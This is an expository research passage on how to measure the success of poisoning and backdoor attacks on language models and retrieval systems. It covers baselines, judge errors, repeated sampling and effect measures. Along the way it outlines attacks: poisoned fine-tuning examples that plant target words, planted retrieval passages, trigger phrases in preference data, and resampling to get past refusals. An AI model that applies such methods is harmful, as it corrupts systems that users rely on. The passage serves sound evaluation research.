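In free text, the attacker may want a particular word to appear somewhere in a poem or a story. Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PoisonForge* on 12 language models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 ordinary examples from 20 tasks, plus ten poisoned examples from a different task, such as writing a poem for a given title. Each poisoned response mentioned something the attacker wanted to promote, such as "Guatemala" or "1997". They used no trigger, since the task itself was meant to bring out the behaviour.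 They then gave the model 500 new inputs for that task and counted the attack as successful on each input where the word appeared anywhere in the response.

In one experiment, each poisoned poem contained the word exactly once. The mean attack success rate was 33.7% for poems with a target length of 100 words, 26.0% for 500 words and 11.4% for 1,000 words.

Accidental hits can't explain that decline, because a longer text gives a word more chances to appear without poisoning. If each 100-word stretch of a clean model's poem independently had a 0.5% chance of containing "Guatemala", a 1,000-word poem would have about a 4.9% chance (1 - 0.995^10). The baseline should therefore rise with length, and if it does, the effect of the poison falls even more steeply than the raw rates.

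It is unclear how high the baselines were. Sun and colleagues report that the models never mentioned the target words before fine-tuning, but they checked this on the ordinary tasks, not on the poems and stories they used to measure attack success. The baseline on poems is probably above zero for one target word, "birds". *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026), a later study by three of the same researchers, found that an unpoisoned model already used that word when writing verse. An attack with that target had a 92% success rate, but the poison may not have caused some of those successes.

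*PoisonForge* attributes the decline in success rate with length mainly to dilution, because one word is a smaller part of a long response and so gives the model a weaker training signal. The researchers tested this on a single model by fixing where the word appeared in the poisoned poems. With 1,000-word poems, placing "Guatemala" in the first fifth raised the success rate from 15.4% to 55.6%, and placing it in the last fifth raised it to 43.8%. This is strong evidence that the task and length alone don't determine the rate, but weaker evidence for dilution, because moving a word doesn't change its share of the text. Another possible explanation is that the model learns more easily when the word always appears in about the same place.

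*Localize-and-Detect* provides more direct support for dilution. Shortening the poisoned responses on a story task, while keeping every mention of the target, raised the median success rate. Letting the same models write up to 1,024 tokens instead of 512 at test time also raised the median success rate on that task, from 16.7% to 28.9%. Comparing tasks with different length limits would therefore mix this effect with any difference in vulnerability.

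The success rate also varied with how much freedom a task left the writer. *PoisonForge* reports mean rates of 38.8% for poems, 22.0% for stories expanded from a summary and 12.3% for stories built around given facts. The researchers attribute this to prescribed facts leaving less room for an unrelated word. They also had GPT-4o rate the freedom of these tasks and a fourth one, and found a rank correlation of 0.80 between its ratings and attack success. With only four tasks, one in six random orderings would give a correlation at least that high, so the pattern is suggestive at most.

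"Constrained" can therefore mean two things. In classification, the small set of possible outputs always includes the target, so accidental hits are common. When the input largely dictates a story's content, the target usually does not fit the story, so accidental hits are probably rare and the behaviour may also be harder to teach.

### Between labels and free text

Multiple-choice questions have few possible answers, but the baseline also depends on how hard the questions are. Suppose the attacker wants the model to answer C every time, and the test leaves out questions for which C is correct. If there are four options and the model's errors are spread evenly across the three wrong ones, a model that gets 94% of the questions right has a p0 of 2%, while one that gets 40% right has a p0 of 20%. If the model tends to choose C when unsure, p0 on the harder test could approach 60%. Sun and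 colleagues did not test multiple choice, and they caution that their findings may not carry over to it.

Open factual questions allow many more wrong answers than tasks with only a few possible outputs, so each wrong answer is usually less common. In *PoisonedRAG*, for instance, the attacker's answer probably accounted for only a minority of the errors the system made without poisoning.

When a question has no correct answer, the baseline is how often the unpoisoned model gives the answer the attacker wants, rather than an error rate. Asked to name its favourite colour, a model could give hundreds of answers, but it might say blue 70 times in 100, teal 10 times and ochre never. The baseline is then 70%, 10% or close to zero, depending on which colour the attacker wants. Dividing 100% by the number of colours would give a misleading figure for all three. A strong preference might also affect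 how easily poisoning can change the answer.

Longer free text can also have very high baselines if the target is a common phrase. In *Localize-and-Detect*, one model fine-tuned only on ordinary data used "make sure" in 74% of its summaries of conversations. None of the summaries sampled from the model before fine-tuning contained the phrase. An attacker who targeted this phrase would start from a p0 of 74%, but a researcher who measured the baseline on the original model would estimate it at about zero.

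Code resembles the colour question because a programming language permits endlessly many programs, but programmers write most routine lines in a few usual ways. Suppose a program has to compute a file's checksum and the attacker wants it to use MD5, an outdated method, instead of the safer SHA-256. If a clean model picks MD5 in 30% of its answers, the baseline is 30%. If the attacker instead wants the program to contact one particular web address, the baseline is close to zero, even though the task and the programming language are the same. In *FLOATDOOR*, the baseline for insecure code would probably have been lower if the attacker had wanted one specific weakness.

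## How scoring rules and repeated sampling change the baseline

The unpoisoned baseline rate, p0, also depends on how a researcher scores the clean model's outputs. More of them count as the target behaviour under a broad success criterion than under a narrow one, and a careless judge counts some that do not meet the criterion. The rate also rises if the model gets several attempts at each test case. These choices affect the attack success rate, p1, too, but often by a different amount.

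### Broad and narrow success criteria

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) scored the same attack with a narrow and a broad criterion. They told a "teacher" model to love a target, such as Catholicism, and to answer ordinary requests concisely. They removed the answers in which a keyword filter or another language model detected the target, then fine-tuned other models on the rest. They fine-tuned the clean models on answers the teacher gave without the instruction to love the target.

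They then asked each model 50 variants of a question such as "name your favourite religion". Their specific criterion accepts any answer that contains "catholic". Their neighbourhood criterion also accepts "christian" and "orthodox". These are the results for two models trained on answers from GPT-4.1:

| Model | Criterion | Clean model (p0) | Poisoned model (p1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
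| OLMo-2 | specific | 0% | 40% | 40 |
| OLMo-2 | neighbourhood | 12% | 52% | 40 |
| Gemma-3 | specific | 0% | 10% | 10 |
| Gemma-3 | neighbourhood | 8% | 48% | 40 |

The broader criterion raised p0 and p1 in both models. In OLMo-2, both rose by the same amount, so the difference from baseline stayed at 40 points. In Gemma-3, p1 rose far more than p0, which suggests that poisoning mostly taught the model to name Christianity in general. The attack looks four times as effective on OLMo-2 as on Gemma-3 under the specific criterion, but equally effective on both under the broader one. Which result matters depends on whether the attacker wants to promote Catholicism or any form of Christianity.

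A broader criterion can also raise p1 without raising the baseline. When the target was Stalin, the neighbourhood criterion also accepted Lenin, Putin and Khrushchev. GPT-4.1, trained on poisoned answers from Gemma-3, met the specific criterion in 16% of cases and the neighbourhood criterion in 47%, while the clean model never met either. The same model's rates for Catholicism were 80% and 84%. The gap between the two targets is 64 points under the specific criterion and 37 under the neighbourhood criterion.

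Even the specific criteria differ in breadth. The United Kingdom criterion accepts "England", "Scotland", "Wales" and "British", whereas the Catholicism criterion accepts only words containing "catholic".

Small gaps between the two criteria may be due to chance. After one attack, GPT-4.1 mini named Reagan in 76% of its answers but named Reagan, Bush or Coolidge in 70%. The second rate could not be lower if both described the same answers, so they probably come from separate runs. With 50 questions, each answer changes the rate by two percentage points, and Gemma-3's clean rate of 8% represents four answers.

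The wording of the question affects the baseline as much as the list of accepted words does. A clean GPT-4.1 never named Stalin as its favourite leader, but it named him in 36% of answers about its least favourite. Draganov and colleagues also used yes-or-no questions to test whether poisoning could make a Llama model claim to be conscious or smarter than people and other models. The clean model claimed to be conscious in 16% of cases and smarter in 10%, while the poisoned models did so in 56% and 100%. The same clean Llama model had a rate of zero on the open questions about presidents and religions.

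### Two conditions for comparing rates

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. They argue that comparing two rates is meaningful if the underlying probabilities are comparable (conceptual coherence) and the reported rates measure those probabilities accurately (measurement validity).

They illustrate conceptual coherence with a medical trial. Comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one would be incoherent. If the researchers used the same period but overlooked half of the deaths in one group, the comparison would be coherent but the measurement invalid. A larger sample would solve neither problem, because it only reduces random error.

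To define the underlying probability, a researcher has to specify what counts as success, which requests the attacker might make, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's knowledge and resources. In practice, the judge substitutes for the definition of success, and the test prompts substitute for the range of requests. Comparisons that use the same judge and procedure everywhere can still be invalid, because a judge may be reliable on one system's outputs and unreliable on another's. Valid comparisons sometimes use different procedures. For example, a test for toxic speech in Canada needs one definition of toxicity but different materials in English and French.

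Chouldechova and colleagues also discuss comparisons between categories of harm, which raise the same difficulty as comparisons between tasks. If the adult content prompts are easy and the hate speech prompts are hard, a gap between their attack success rates may reflect the prompts rather than the model. They accept such a comparison when the prompts in each category represent the harmful requests that users send, but the result then describes only how often the system misbehaves in real use.

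Their analysis covers attacks through prompts. They say that attacks using model weights or fine-tuning services need a different setup, which they do not develop. For a jailbreak, the natural baseline is the same model's response to the unaltered prompt. For poisoning, the baseline has to come from a clean model, and the underlying probability also depends on the dose and the training procedure. But the two conditions still apply, and the arithmetic of repeated sampling and judge error is the same however the attacker caused the behaviour.

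### Repeated sampling

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one prompt can produce many different answers. If the target behaviour appears with probability p in each of K independent attempts, the probability that it appears at least once is

1 - (1 - p)^K.

A behaviour with a probability of 1% per attempt will therefore appear at least once in 392 attempts with probability 0.98.

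Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a comparison between two jailbreaks that were given different numbers of attempts at each prompt. The first, from Huang and colleagues, leaves the prompt alone and varies the settings that control the model's random choices. They sampled eight answers under each of 49 settings, used a scoring model to pick the most promising of the 392, and had a judge assess that one. The rival method, which adds an optimised string of characters to the prompt, got one answer per prompt. On a Llama 2 model, the reported success rates were 89% for the first method and 31% for the second. But the 89% is roughly the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts, while the 31% is the chance of success in a single attempt, so the two rates measure different things and are not directly comparable.

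Repeated sampling affects the baseline in the same way. Suppose a clean model has a 1% chance of showing the target behaviour on each attempt, a poisoned model has a 10% chance, and a test case counts as a success if any attempt succeeds.

| Attempts per test case | Clean model (p0) | Poisoned model (p1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 10.0% | 9.0 |
| 20 | 18.2% | 87.8% | 69.6 |
| 50 | 39.5% | 99.5% | 60.0 |
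| 392 | 98.1% | 100.0% | 1.9 |

The models are the same in every row, yet the difference from baseline ranges from about 2 to 70 points. Measuring p0 with the same number of attempts as p1 is necessary, but it does not make a task with one attempt comparable to a task with 50.

The table assumes that every prompt has the same probability of success. In practice the probabilities vary, and the average does not show how much. If each prompt succeeds 20% of the time, 49 attempts will produce at least one success on almost every prompt. If instead a fifth of the prompts always succeed and the rest never do, the rate after 49 attempts will still be 20%. Converting a single-attempt rate into a 49-attempt rate therefore requires results for each prompt.

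Chouldechova and colleagues observed this effect when they repeated the experiment on Llama 2 13B Chat, with 100 prompts and 49 samples per prompt under each setting. The single-attempt success rate stayed near 20% under most settings, but the share of prompts with at least one success rose with the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. A higher temperature lowered the chance of success on many prompts but raised it slightly above zero on others, and 49 attempts were often enough to produce at least one success on those.

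They then tested how often an attacker could succeed by repeating an unaltered prompt. They took 160 prompts from a large jailbreak study by Chu and colleagues and sampled 50 answers to each from Llama 2 7B Chat at a temperature of 2.0. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the prompts. The best jailbreak in the original study had a reported rate of 88% on that model, also with about 50 attempts per prompt. The two experiments used different judges, so the five-point gap means little. But the original study compared its jailbreaks with a 31% baseline from one attempt per prompt, so much of the 57-point advantage could come from the extra attempts and the higher temperature.

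### Harmless prompts in a test of harm

A single-attempt baseline of 31% is high for a model trained to refuse harmful requests. In the study by Chu and colleagues, baselines ranged from 31% for Llama 2 7B Chat to 52% for Vicuna 7B, and reached 80% to 94% in some categories, including adult content and the disclosure of AI use.

Chu and colleagues wrote ten prompts for each of 16 categories of activity that AI companies restrict. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that many were harmless. The adult content prompts included requests for dating app tips and an explanation of how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. A helpful answer to these would not break the companies' rules under any reasonable reading, but it counted as a success.

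The prompts on political activities had a similar problem. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy at the time for one prompt, would arguably violate it for seven, and would not violate it for two. Several prompts only asked whether the model could do something, such as write campaign materials, without giving it the details it would need. Llama 3 refused the one prompt that clearly asked for something forbidden.

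The high baselines are therefore poor evidence that the models were unsafe. Subtracting them does not fully correct the comparison, because the harmless prompts remain in the denominator. Suppose one category has eight harmless prompts, which the model always answers, and two harmful ones, which it refuses. Another category has ten harmful prompts, and the model refuses them all. An attack that makes the model answer everything raises the rate by 20 points in the first category and by 100 in the second, although it worked on every harmful prompt in both. If the harmless prompts were removed, the rise would be 100 points in each.

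### How judge errors create a baseline

Even with a clear criterion and suitable prompts, a judge makes mistakes. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of outputs with the target behaviour that it correctly counts, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of other outputs that it counts by mistake. If a is the true rate of the target behaviour, then

expected measured rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 - a).

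If a clean model never shows the target behaviour, its expected measured rate equals the judge's false positive rate. A judge with a 10% false positive rate therefore gives that model an expected baseline of 10%.

Subtracting this baseline removes only part of the error. Suppose the clean model never shows the target behaviour on either of two tasks, and the poisoned model shows it half the time on both. The judge on task A makes no mistakes, while the judge on task B has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%.

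| Task | True rates, clean and poisoned | Measured p0 | Measured p1 | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% and 50% | 0% | 50% | 50 |
| B | 0% and 50% | 10% | 50% | 40 |

The measured attack success rates are equal, as they should be, but subtracting the baselines creates a false ten-point gap. If a judge has the same error rates for the clean and poisoned models, the measured difference between their success rates is the true difference multiplied by (TPR - FPR), which is 0.8 on task B.

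A judge can have the same overall accuracy on two systems and still distort their measured attack success rates differently. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both systems have a true attack success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the expected measured rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% for the first system, and 90% and 30% for the second. The judge's errors are mostly missed successes on the first system and mostly false alarms on the second.

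Judges have treated systems differently in practice. In one jailbreak study, two judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's safe response style as harmful, which rarely happened with other models. The choice of judge in that study also changed which of two models had the higher attack success rate. A rule-based judge gave rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT-based judge gave 64% and 36%.

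If the error rates are known, rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true rate:

a = (measured rate - FPR) / (TPR - FPR).

On task B, this correction turns the measured 10% and 50% back into 0% and 50%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. To apply it to an attack, a researcher would have people label a sample of outputs, then estimate the judge's TPR and FPR from those labels.

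The correction fails when TPR and FPR are equal, because the judge then counts outputs equally often whether or not they show the target behaviour. The correction becomes unstable as the two rates get closer. With a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 50%, a sampling error of 3 points in the measured rate becomes an error of 30 points in the estimate. The correction can also produce impossible estimates. On task B, a measured rate of 8% would give an estimate of -2.5%.

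Rare behaviours are especially hard to measure with an imperfect judge. Suppose a judge wrongly counts 5 of 50 harmless outputs as showing the behaviour, so that its false positive rate is probably between 4% and 21%. If the measured rate is 12% and the true positive rate is 90%, the estimated true rate is about 9% for a false positive rate of 4%, 2.5% for one of 10%, and negative for one of 21%. Using this judge to determine whether the baseline is zero would require a much larger labelled sample.

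A judge's error rates, even if measured precisely, are of little use for correcting scores on outputs unlike those they were measured on. The judge may make more mistakes on a poisoned model's outputs than on a clean model's, and the same correction would then be wrong for at least one of the models.

### Mentioning the target and endorsing it

This problem appears in the evaluation of poisoned search databases. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) introduced Aligned RAG Evaluation, in which a system answers each question using the original database and one with planted texts, each with and without a defence. The question, the attacker's answer, the language model and its sampling settings stay the same across these four conditions, so a researcher can compare the results for each question. The method also saves the retrieved passages and has the system answer again without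 the poisoned ones, to check whether the result depended on them.

Dahal and Xiong used planted texts from *PoisonedRAG* on 100 questions each from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, and Natural Questions, which come from real searches. They first counted an answer as a success if it contained the attacker's answer, the rule that *PoisonedRAG* uses. They then had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response endorsed that answer, without telling it which condition the response came from. These are the counts for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with no defence:

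| Dataset | Poisoned passages per question | Contain the target | Endorse the target | Judge uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 1 | 60 | 35 | 9 |
| Natural Questions | 1 | 64 | 42 | 11 |
| HotpotQA | 5 | 96 | 77 | 10 |
| Natural Questions | 5 | 92 | 59 | 25 |

On HotpotQA with one poisoned passage, 60 responses contained the attacker's target answer, but only 35 clearly endorsed it. A response can name the target in order to reject it. Dahal and Xiong read 20 responses that contained the target only after they added a defence, and 14 of them questioned or rejected the poisoned evidence.

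The scoring rule also affects the comparison between datasets. With five poisoned passages, HotpotQA is 4 points above Natural Questions by string matching and 18 points above it by endorsement. But the judge was uncertain about 25 of the Natural Questions responses. If all the uncertain responses were endorsements, the gap would shrink to 3 points (87% versus 84%).

These counts also give a rough estimate of string matching's false positive rate, assuming the judge's labels are correct and every response that endorses the target also contains it. On HotpotQA with one poisoned passage, string matching wrongly counted as successes 25 of the 65 responses that did not clearly endorse the target, or 38%. If the nine uncertain responses were endorsements, the figure would be 16 of 56, or 29%. With the original database, only 17 of 100 responses contained the target, so the false positive rate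 there was at most 17%.

String matching therefore seems to make more mistakes when the database is poisoned, probably because the planted text contains the attacker's answer, which the model may discuss before rejecting. Subtracting the string-matching baseline would leave some of these mentions in the result, and applying the higher error rate to both conditions would make the corrected baseline negative. Judging whether the model endorses the attacker's answer in both conditions would be better, but Dahal and Xiong report endorsement counts only for the poisoned database.

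The endorsement judge is imperfect too. People labelled 100 responses without knowing which condition they came from, and 95 of these had a defined target. The judge gave a definite verdict on 69 of the 95 and agreed with the human label on 64 of those (93%). It was uncertain about the other 26. Dahal and Xiong deliberately included many difficult cases, so agreement may be higher on ordinary responses. The agreement rate doesn't separate missed endorsements from false alarms, so it doesn't give the TPR and FPR that the correction requires.

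## Differences, ratios, odds and Abbott-corrected rates

Once a researcher has measured p0 and p1 in the same way, the most common ways to compare them are to subtract the baseline p0 from p1, divide p1 by p0, compare their odds, or calculate how much of the gap between p0 and 100% the attack has closed. Which of two tasks shows the larger effect sometimes depends on the measure, because each one defines the size of the effect differently.

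### What each measure computes

The last two columns apply each measure to a rise from 1% to 10% and to a rise from 90% to 99%.

| Measure | Formula | Range for a given p0 | 1% to 10% | 90% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from baseline | p1 - p0 | -p0 to 1 - p0 | 9 points | 9 points |
| Rate ratio | p1 / p0 | 0 to 1/p0 | 10 | 1.1 |
| Odds ratio | [p1/(1 - p1)] / [p0/(1 - p0)] | 0 to infinity | 11 | 11 |
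| Abbott-corrected rate | (p1 - p0) / (1 - p0) | -p0/(1 - p0) to 1 | 9.1% | 90% |

The difference from baseline is the net number of extra cases per 100 that show the target behaviour because of the poison. If p0 is zero, the difference equals the attack success rate. A high p0 limits how large the difference can be. An attack on a task with a 90% baseline can add at most 10 percentage points, even if it works every time.

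The rate ratio shows how many times as common the behaviour has become. It also has a low ceiling when the baseline is high. With a baseline of 90%, for example, the ratio cannot exceed about 1.1. At p0 = 0 the ratio is undefined, because the formula divides by zero. A usual workaround is to add half a case to each count, but the result then depends mostly on the size of the test. An increase from 0 to 60 cases in 100 gives a ratio of 121, while an increase from 0 to 600 in 1,000 gives 1,201, even though the rates are the same.

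Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a rate of 80% means odds of 4. The baseline doesn't limit how large the odds ratio can be. The two rises in the table have the same odds ratio because when the behaviour goes from 90% to 99%, its absence goes from 10% to 1%, which is the first rise in reverse. Readers often mistake an odds ratio for a rate ratio, but the two are close only when both rates are low. Like the rate ratio, the odds ratio is undefined at p0 = 0, and it becomes infinite when p1 reaches 100%.

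The Abbott-corrected rate divides the net rise, p1 - p0, by the largest rise possible from the baseline, 1 - p0. It equals the attack success rate when p0 = 0, and for any baseline below 100% it reaches 100% when p1 does. It also equals 1 - (1 - p1)/(1 - p0), the proportion by which poisoning reduced the cases without the target behaviour.

When p0 is close to 1, the Abbott-corrected rate depends on very few cases. With a baseline of 95%, a one-point change in p1 moves it by 20 points. It can also fall far below zero. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, a Llama model went from complying with 97 of 99 harmful requests to complying with 94. The difference from baseline is -3 points, but the Abbott-corrected rate is -150%, because the drop of three requests is divided by the two that the model had not complied with at baseline.

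The inserted-word attack on Mistral in *BackdoorLLM* shows the same effect in the other direction. It raised compliance with harmful requests from 83.21% in the original model to 89.80%. The difference is only 6.6 percentage points and the rate ratio is 1.08, but the Abbott-corrected rate is 39% because the original model refused so few requests.

### Insects that would have died anyway

The Abbott correction comes from insecticide tests. Some insects in a sprayed batch would have died without the poison, so the batch's death rate overstates the poison's effect. *A Method of Computing the Effectiveness of an Insecticide* (Abbott, 1925) adjusted for these deaths with a formula that Tattersfield and Morris had used a year earlier.

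Finney (1952), in *Probit Analysis*, derived it from the rule for combining independent probabilities. Suppose a proportion C of the insects would die without any poison, and the poison kills a proportion P of those that would otherwise survive. The total death rate is then

P' = C + P(1 - C).

Solving for P gives

P = (P' - C)/(1 - C),

which is the Abbott-corrected rate with C in place of p0 and P' in place of p1.

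In one of Finney's examples, grain beetles were sprayed with derris, a plant poison. The control beetles received the same spray without derris, much as a clean model is trained the same way without the poisoned examples. The spray alone affected 21 of 129 beetles, or 16.3%, and Finney took 17% as a working estimate of the natural rate. The lowest concentration of one derris root affected 58 of 126 beetles, or 46.0%. The corrected rate is (0.460 - 0.170)/(1 - 0.170), or 34.9%.

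The correction also reduces the information in a test. If 17% of the beetles would have been counted as affected anyway, only about 105 of the 126 could show whether the poison worked. Finney therefore gave such results less weight.

When fewer insects die in a treated batch than the natural rate predicts, the formula gives a negative death rate. Finney wrote that a negative rate has no meaning but kept such values in the calculation so that each observation had its proper influence on the overall estimate. For the same reason, a researcher who averages corrected attack success rates should not replace the negative ones with zero.

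Insecticide testers still use the correction, which is part of the standard procedure in the Insecticide Resistance Action Committee's *Test Methods Introduction and Overview*. The correction's derivation assumes that natural deaths and deaths from the insecticide occur independently, and applying it to poisoned models requires a similar assumption.

### HotpotQA against Natural Questions

Dahal and Xiong repeated the *PoisonedRAG* attack on the model Mistral-7B-Instruct. With the original databases, the attacker's answer appeared in 19 of 100 responses on HotpotQA and 5 of 100 on Natural Questions. It appeared in 80 and 72 responses, respectively, with one poisoned passage per question, and in 100 and 98 with five. The model, search component and number of poisoned passages were the same for both datasets, so a difference in dose cannot explain the gap between the datasets.

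| Measure | HotpotQA, one passage | Natural Questions, one passage | HotpotQA, five passages | Natural Questions, five passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 80% | 72% | 100% | 98% |
| Difference from baseline | 61 points | 67 points | 81 points | 93 points |
| Rate ratio | 4.2 | 14.4 | 5.3 | 19.6 |
| Odds ratio | 17 | 49 | infinite | 931 |
| Abbott-corrected rate | 75% | 71% | 100% | 98% |

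With one passage, the attack looks stronger on HotpotQA by the raw rate and the Abbott-corrected rate, and stronger on Natural Questions by the other three measures. The difference and the Abbott-corrected rate both subtract the baseline, but the Abbott-corrected rate then divides by the share of responses that did not already contain the attacker's answer. The attack gained a net 61 of 81 such responses (75%) on HotpotQA and 67 of 95 (71%) on Natural Questions.

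The rate ratios differ so much mainly because of the baselines. If the unpoisoned system had given the attacker's answer to four Natural Questions instead of five, the rate ratio would have been 18, and with six it would have been 12. In either case, the difference from baseline would have changed by only one point. The odds ratio is also sensitive to small changes when the attack success rate is near 100%. With five passages it is infinite on HotpotQA, but a single failure in the 100 responses would have reduced it to 422, well below the figure for Natural Questions.

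Which measure to use depends on what someone wants to know. An operator deciding which database to clean first would want the difference, because it estimates how many responses per 100 the cleaning would change. If both systems receive the same number of questions, Natural Questions comes first. The Abbott-corrected rate is more useful to someone who wants to know how often the attack works on questions that would not count as successes without the poisoning.

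The rate ratio is useful to an investigator who sees a suspicious answer and wants to know whether the database is poisoned. The attacker's answer is 14.4 times as likely from the poisoned Natural Questions system as from the unpoisoned one, but only 4.2 times as likely on HotpotQA. If the investigator initially put the odds of poisoning at 1 to 100, seeing the answer would raise the probability to about 13% on Natural Questions and 4% on HotpotQA. The odds ratio has a less direct use, mostly in logistic regression, which estimates how several factors together change the odds of an outcome.

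None of these numbers shows which dataset is more vulnerable. Each dataset has 100 questions, so the 6-point gap between their differences and the 5-point gap between their Abbott-corrected rates could both be due to chance.

### Dropping cases instead of subtracting

Many researchers adjust for the baseline by dropping test cases that already show the target behaviour or that the model already gets wrong.

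Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, did this in a study of adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a model misclassify them. Their attacks alter images at test time and involve no poisoning, but the arithmetic is the same. They count an attack as successful when it makes the classifier misclassify an image that it had classified correctly. They also give a formula for the accuracy that remains after the attack:

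accuracy after attack = accuracy before attack × (1 - ASR).

If p0 is the error rate before the attack and p1 the error rate after it, the two accuracies are 1 - p0 and 1 - p1. Rearranging the formula then gives

ASR = (p1 - p0)/(1 - p0),

so dropping the misclassified images produces exactly the Abbott-corrected rate. For example, if a classifier gets 80% of images right and the attack succeeds on 90% of those, its accuracy falls to 8%. The error rate goes from 20% to 92%, and 72/80 is 90%.

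The match is exact because Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attack only the images that the classifier got right and count all the others as errors afterwards. No image can go from wrong to right. Poisoning offers no such guarantee, since it may remove the target behaviour from some cases while adding it to others. If poisoning adds the behaviour to a share g of all cases and removes it from a share h, then

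rate after dropping cases = g/(1 - p0),

Abbott-corrected rate = (g - h)/(1 - p0).

Dropping cases gives a higher figure whenever poisoning removes the behaviour in at least one of them, because the test no longer includes those cases.

Dahal and Xiong saved the responses to each question, so their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA allow a check. The attacker's answer appeared in 17 of 100 responses before the attack, so the attack could add it to only the other 83.

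| Poisoned passages per question | Responses with the target | Gained it | Lost it | Rate after dropping cases | Abbott-corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 46 | 3 | 55.4% | 51.8% |
| 5 | 96 | 79 | 0 | 95.2% | 95.2% |

With one poisoned passage, three responses that had given the attacker's answer without poisoning no longer gave it, and the two methods differ by 3.6 points. The methods agree when there are five poisoned passages, where no response lost the attacker's answer.

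When Dahal and Xiong removed the poisoned passages and ran the model again, the attacker's answer disappeared from 45 of the 46 responses that had gained it with one poisoned passage, and from 74 of the 79 that had gained it with five. So a few of the gains did not depend on the content of the planted text. The model reads only five passages, so five poisoned ones may leave little or no genuine text, and the model might then give the attacker's wrong answer from memory.

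Dropping cases also matches Abbott's correction only if the dropped cases are exactly those that show the target behaviour before poisoning. Researchers who study attacks with a particular target label often drop every misclassified case, which removes more. Suppose that before poisoning a classifier gets 80 of 100 images right, gives the attacker's label to 5 and makes other errors on 15. After poisoning, it gives the attacker's label to 40 of the 80 images it had classified correctly, all 5 that already had that label and 12 of the other 15. The attack success rate is 57% and the Abbott-corrected rate is 52/95, or 55%. Dropping all the misclassified images gives 40/80, or 50%, because it leaves out the 12 images on which the attack replaced one wrong label with another.

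### A failed attack with a success rate of 19%

A failed attack in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* shows how an attack success rate can be above zero without a backdoor when cases that already have the target answer stay in the test. The models were given a handwritten digit and a number from 0 to 9, and had to either add or multiply them. The paper reports that FTrojan, an attack that hides its trigger in the fine patterns of an image, consistently failed to implant a backdoor in these two tasks, but its reported success rates for an ordinary neural network range from 0% to 19%.

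| Task and target answer | Share of problems with that answer | Reported attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| multiplication, 0 | 19% | 19.0% |
| addition, 9 | 10% | 10.2% |
| addition, 13 | 6% | 5.9% |
| multiplication, 24 | 4% | 3.8% |
| multiplication, 1 | 1% | 1.1% |
| multiplication, 81 | 1% | 1.0% |
| addition, 0 | 1% | 1.0% |
| multiplication, 13 | 0% | 0.0% |

The middle column assumes that all 100 pairs of digits are equally common. For example, 19 pairs include a zero, so their product is 0. In every row, the reported success rate is within 0.2 points of the share of problems for which the target is the correct answer.

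The paper's formula leaves those problems out, so an attack that did nothing should score near zero. The calculation probably kept them in, because a network that ignores the trigger and solves almost every problem would then have exactly these "success rates". Comparing them without a baseline would suggest that the multiplication model was five times as vulnerable with the target 0 as with the target 24, but the differences from baseline and the Abbott-corrected rates are all close to zero.

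### When the same prompt gives different answers

Dropping the prompts on which the clean model already shows the target behaviour works much less well when a model's outputs are partly random. Suppose a clean model shows the behaviour 30% of the time on each of 1,000 prompts, and an attack has no effect. In one run of the clean model, about 300 prompts produce the behaviour, and the researcher drops them. Each of the other 700 still has a 30% chance of producing the behaviour in the attacked model, so about 210 do, and the "success rate" is about 30%. The difference from baseline and the Abbott-corrected rate, computed on all 1,000 prompts, are both zero on average.

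The filter fails because a single answer doesn't show whether a prompt tends to produce the behaviour. It would work if 30% of the prompts always produced the behaviour and the rest never did, since the clean run would then identify all of them. Most real sets of prompts probably lie between these extremes. For an attack that does nothing, the expected rate after dropping cases is

p0 - V/(1 - p0),

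where V is the variance of the natural rate across prompts. If half the prompts have a natural rate of 10% and the other half 50%, p0 is still 30% and V is 0.04. The useless attack then gets a success rate of about 24%.

An inconsistent judge can cause the same problem even if the model always gives the same answer. In *SoundBreak*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) added noise to the soundtracks of videos to make models answer questions about the videos wrongly. This is another test-time attack, not a poisoning attack. *SoundBreak* counts an attack as successful when a correct answer becomes incorrect. On AVSD, one of its datasets, a language model judges free-text answers.

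The seven versions of the attack had success rates of 10% to 96% on a multiple-choice dataset and 42% to 59% on AVSD. The version with the lowest rate on AVSD, 42%, had a rate of 15% on multiple choice. Free-text answers may be easier to damage. But if many answers change from correct to incorrect between runs of the model or the judge, even an attack that does nothing would have a high success rate on AVSD. Running the model and the judge twice on the unaltered soundtracks would show how often this happens.

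The same control would correct the calculation for a poisoning attack. After dropping cases based on one clean run, the researcher can run the clean model again on the remaining cases. In the example with 1,000 prompts, the second clean run would also show the behaviour in about 30% of the remaining prompts, which is the proper baseline for that smaller set. Keeping all the cases and comparing the average rates is usually simpler.

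### PoisonBench's adjusted score

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) builds the baseline into its measure of success. It studies poisoning during preference learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from pairs of responses, one marked as better than the other. One attack added the question "What do you think?" to the user's request as a trigger and rewrote the better response to mention "Tesla", "Trump", "Starbucks" or "immigration". The poisoned pairs made up 3% of the training data.

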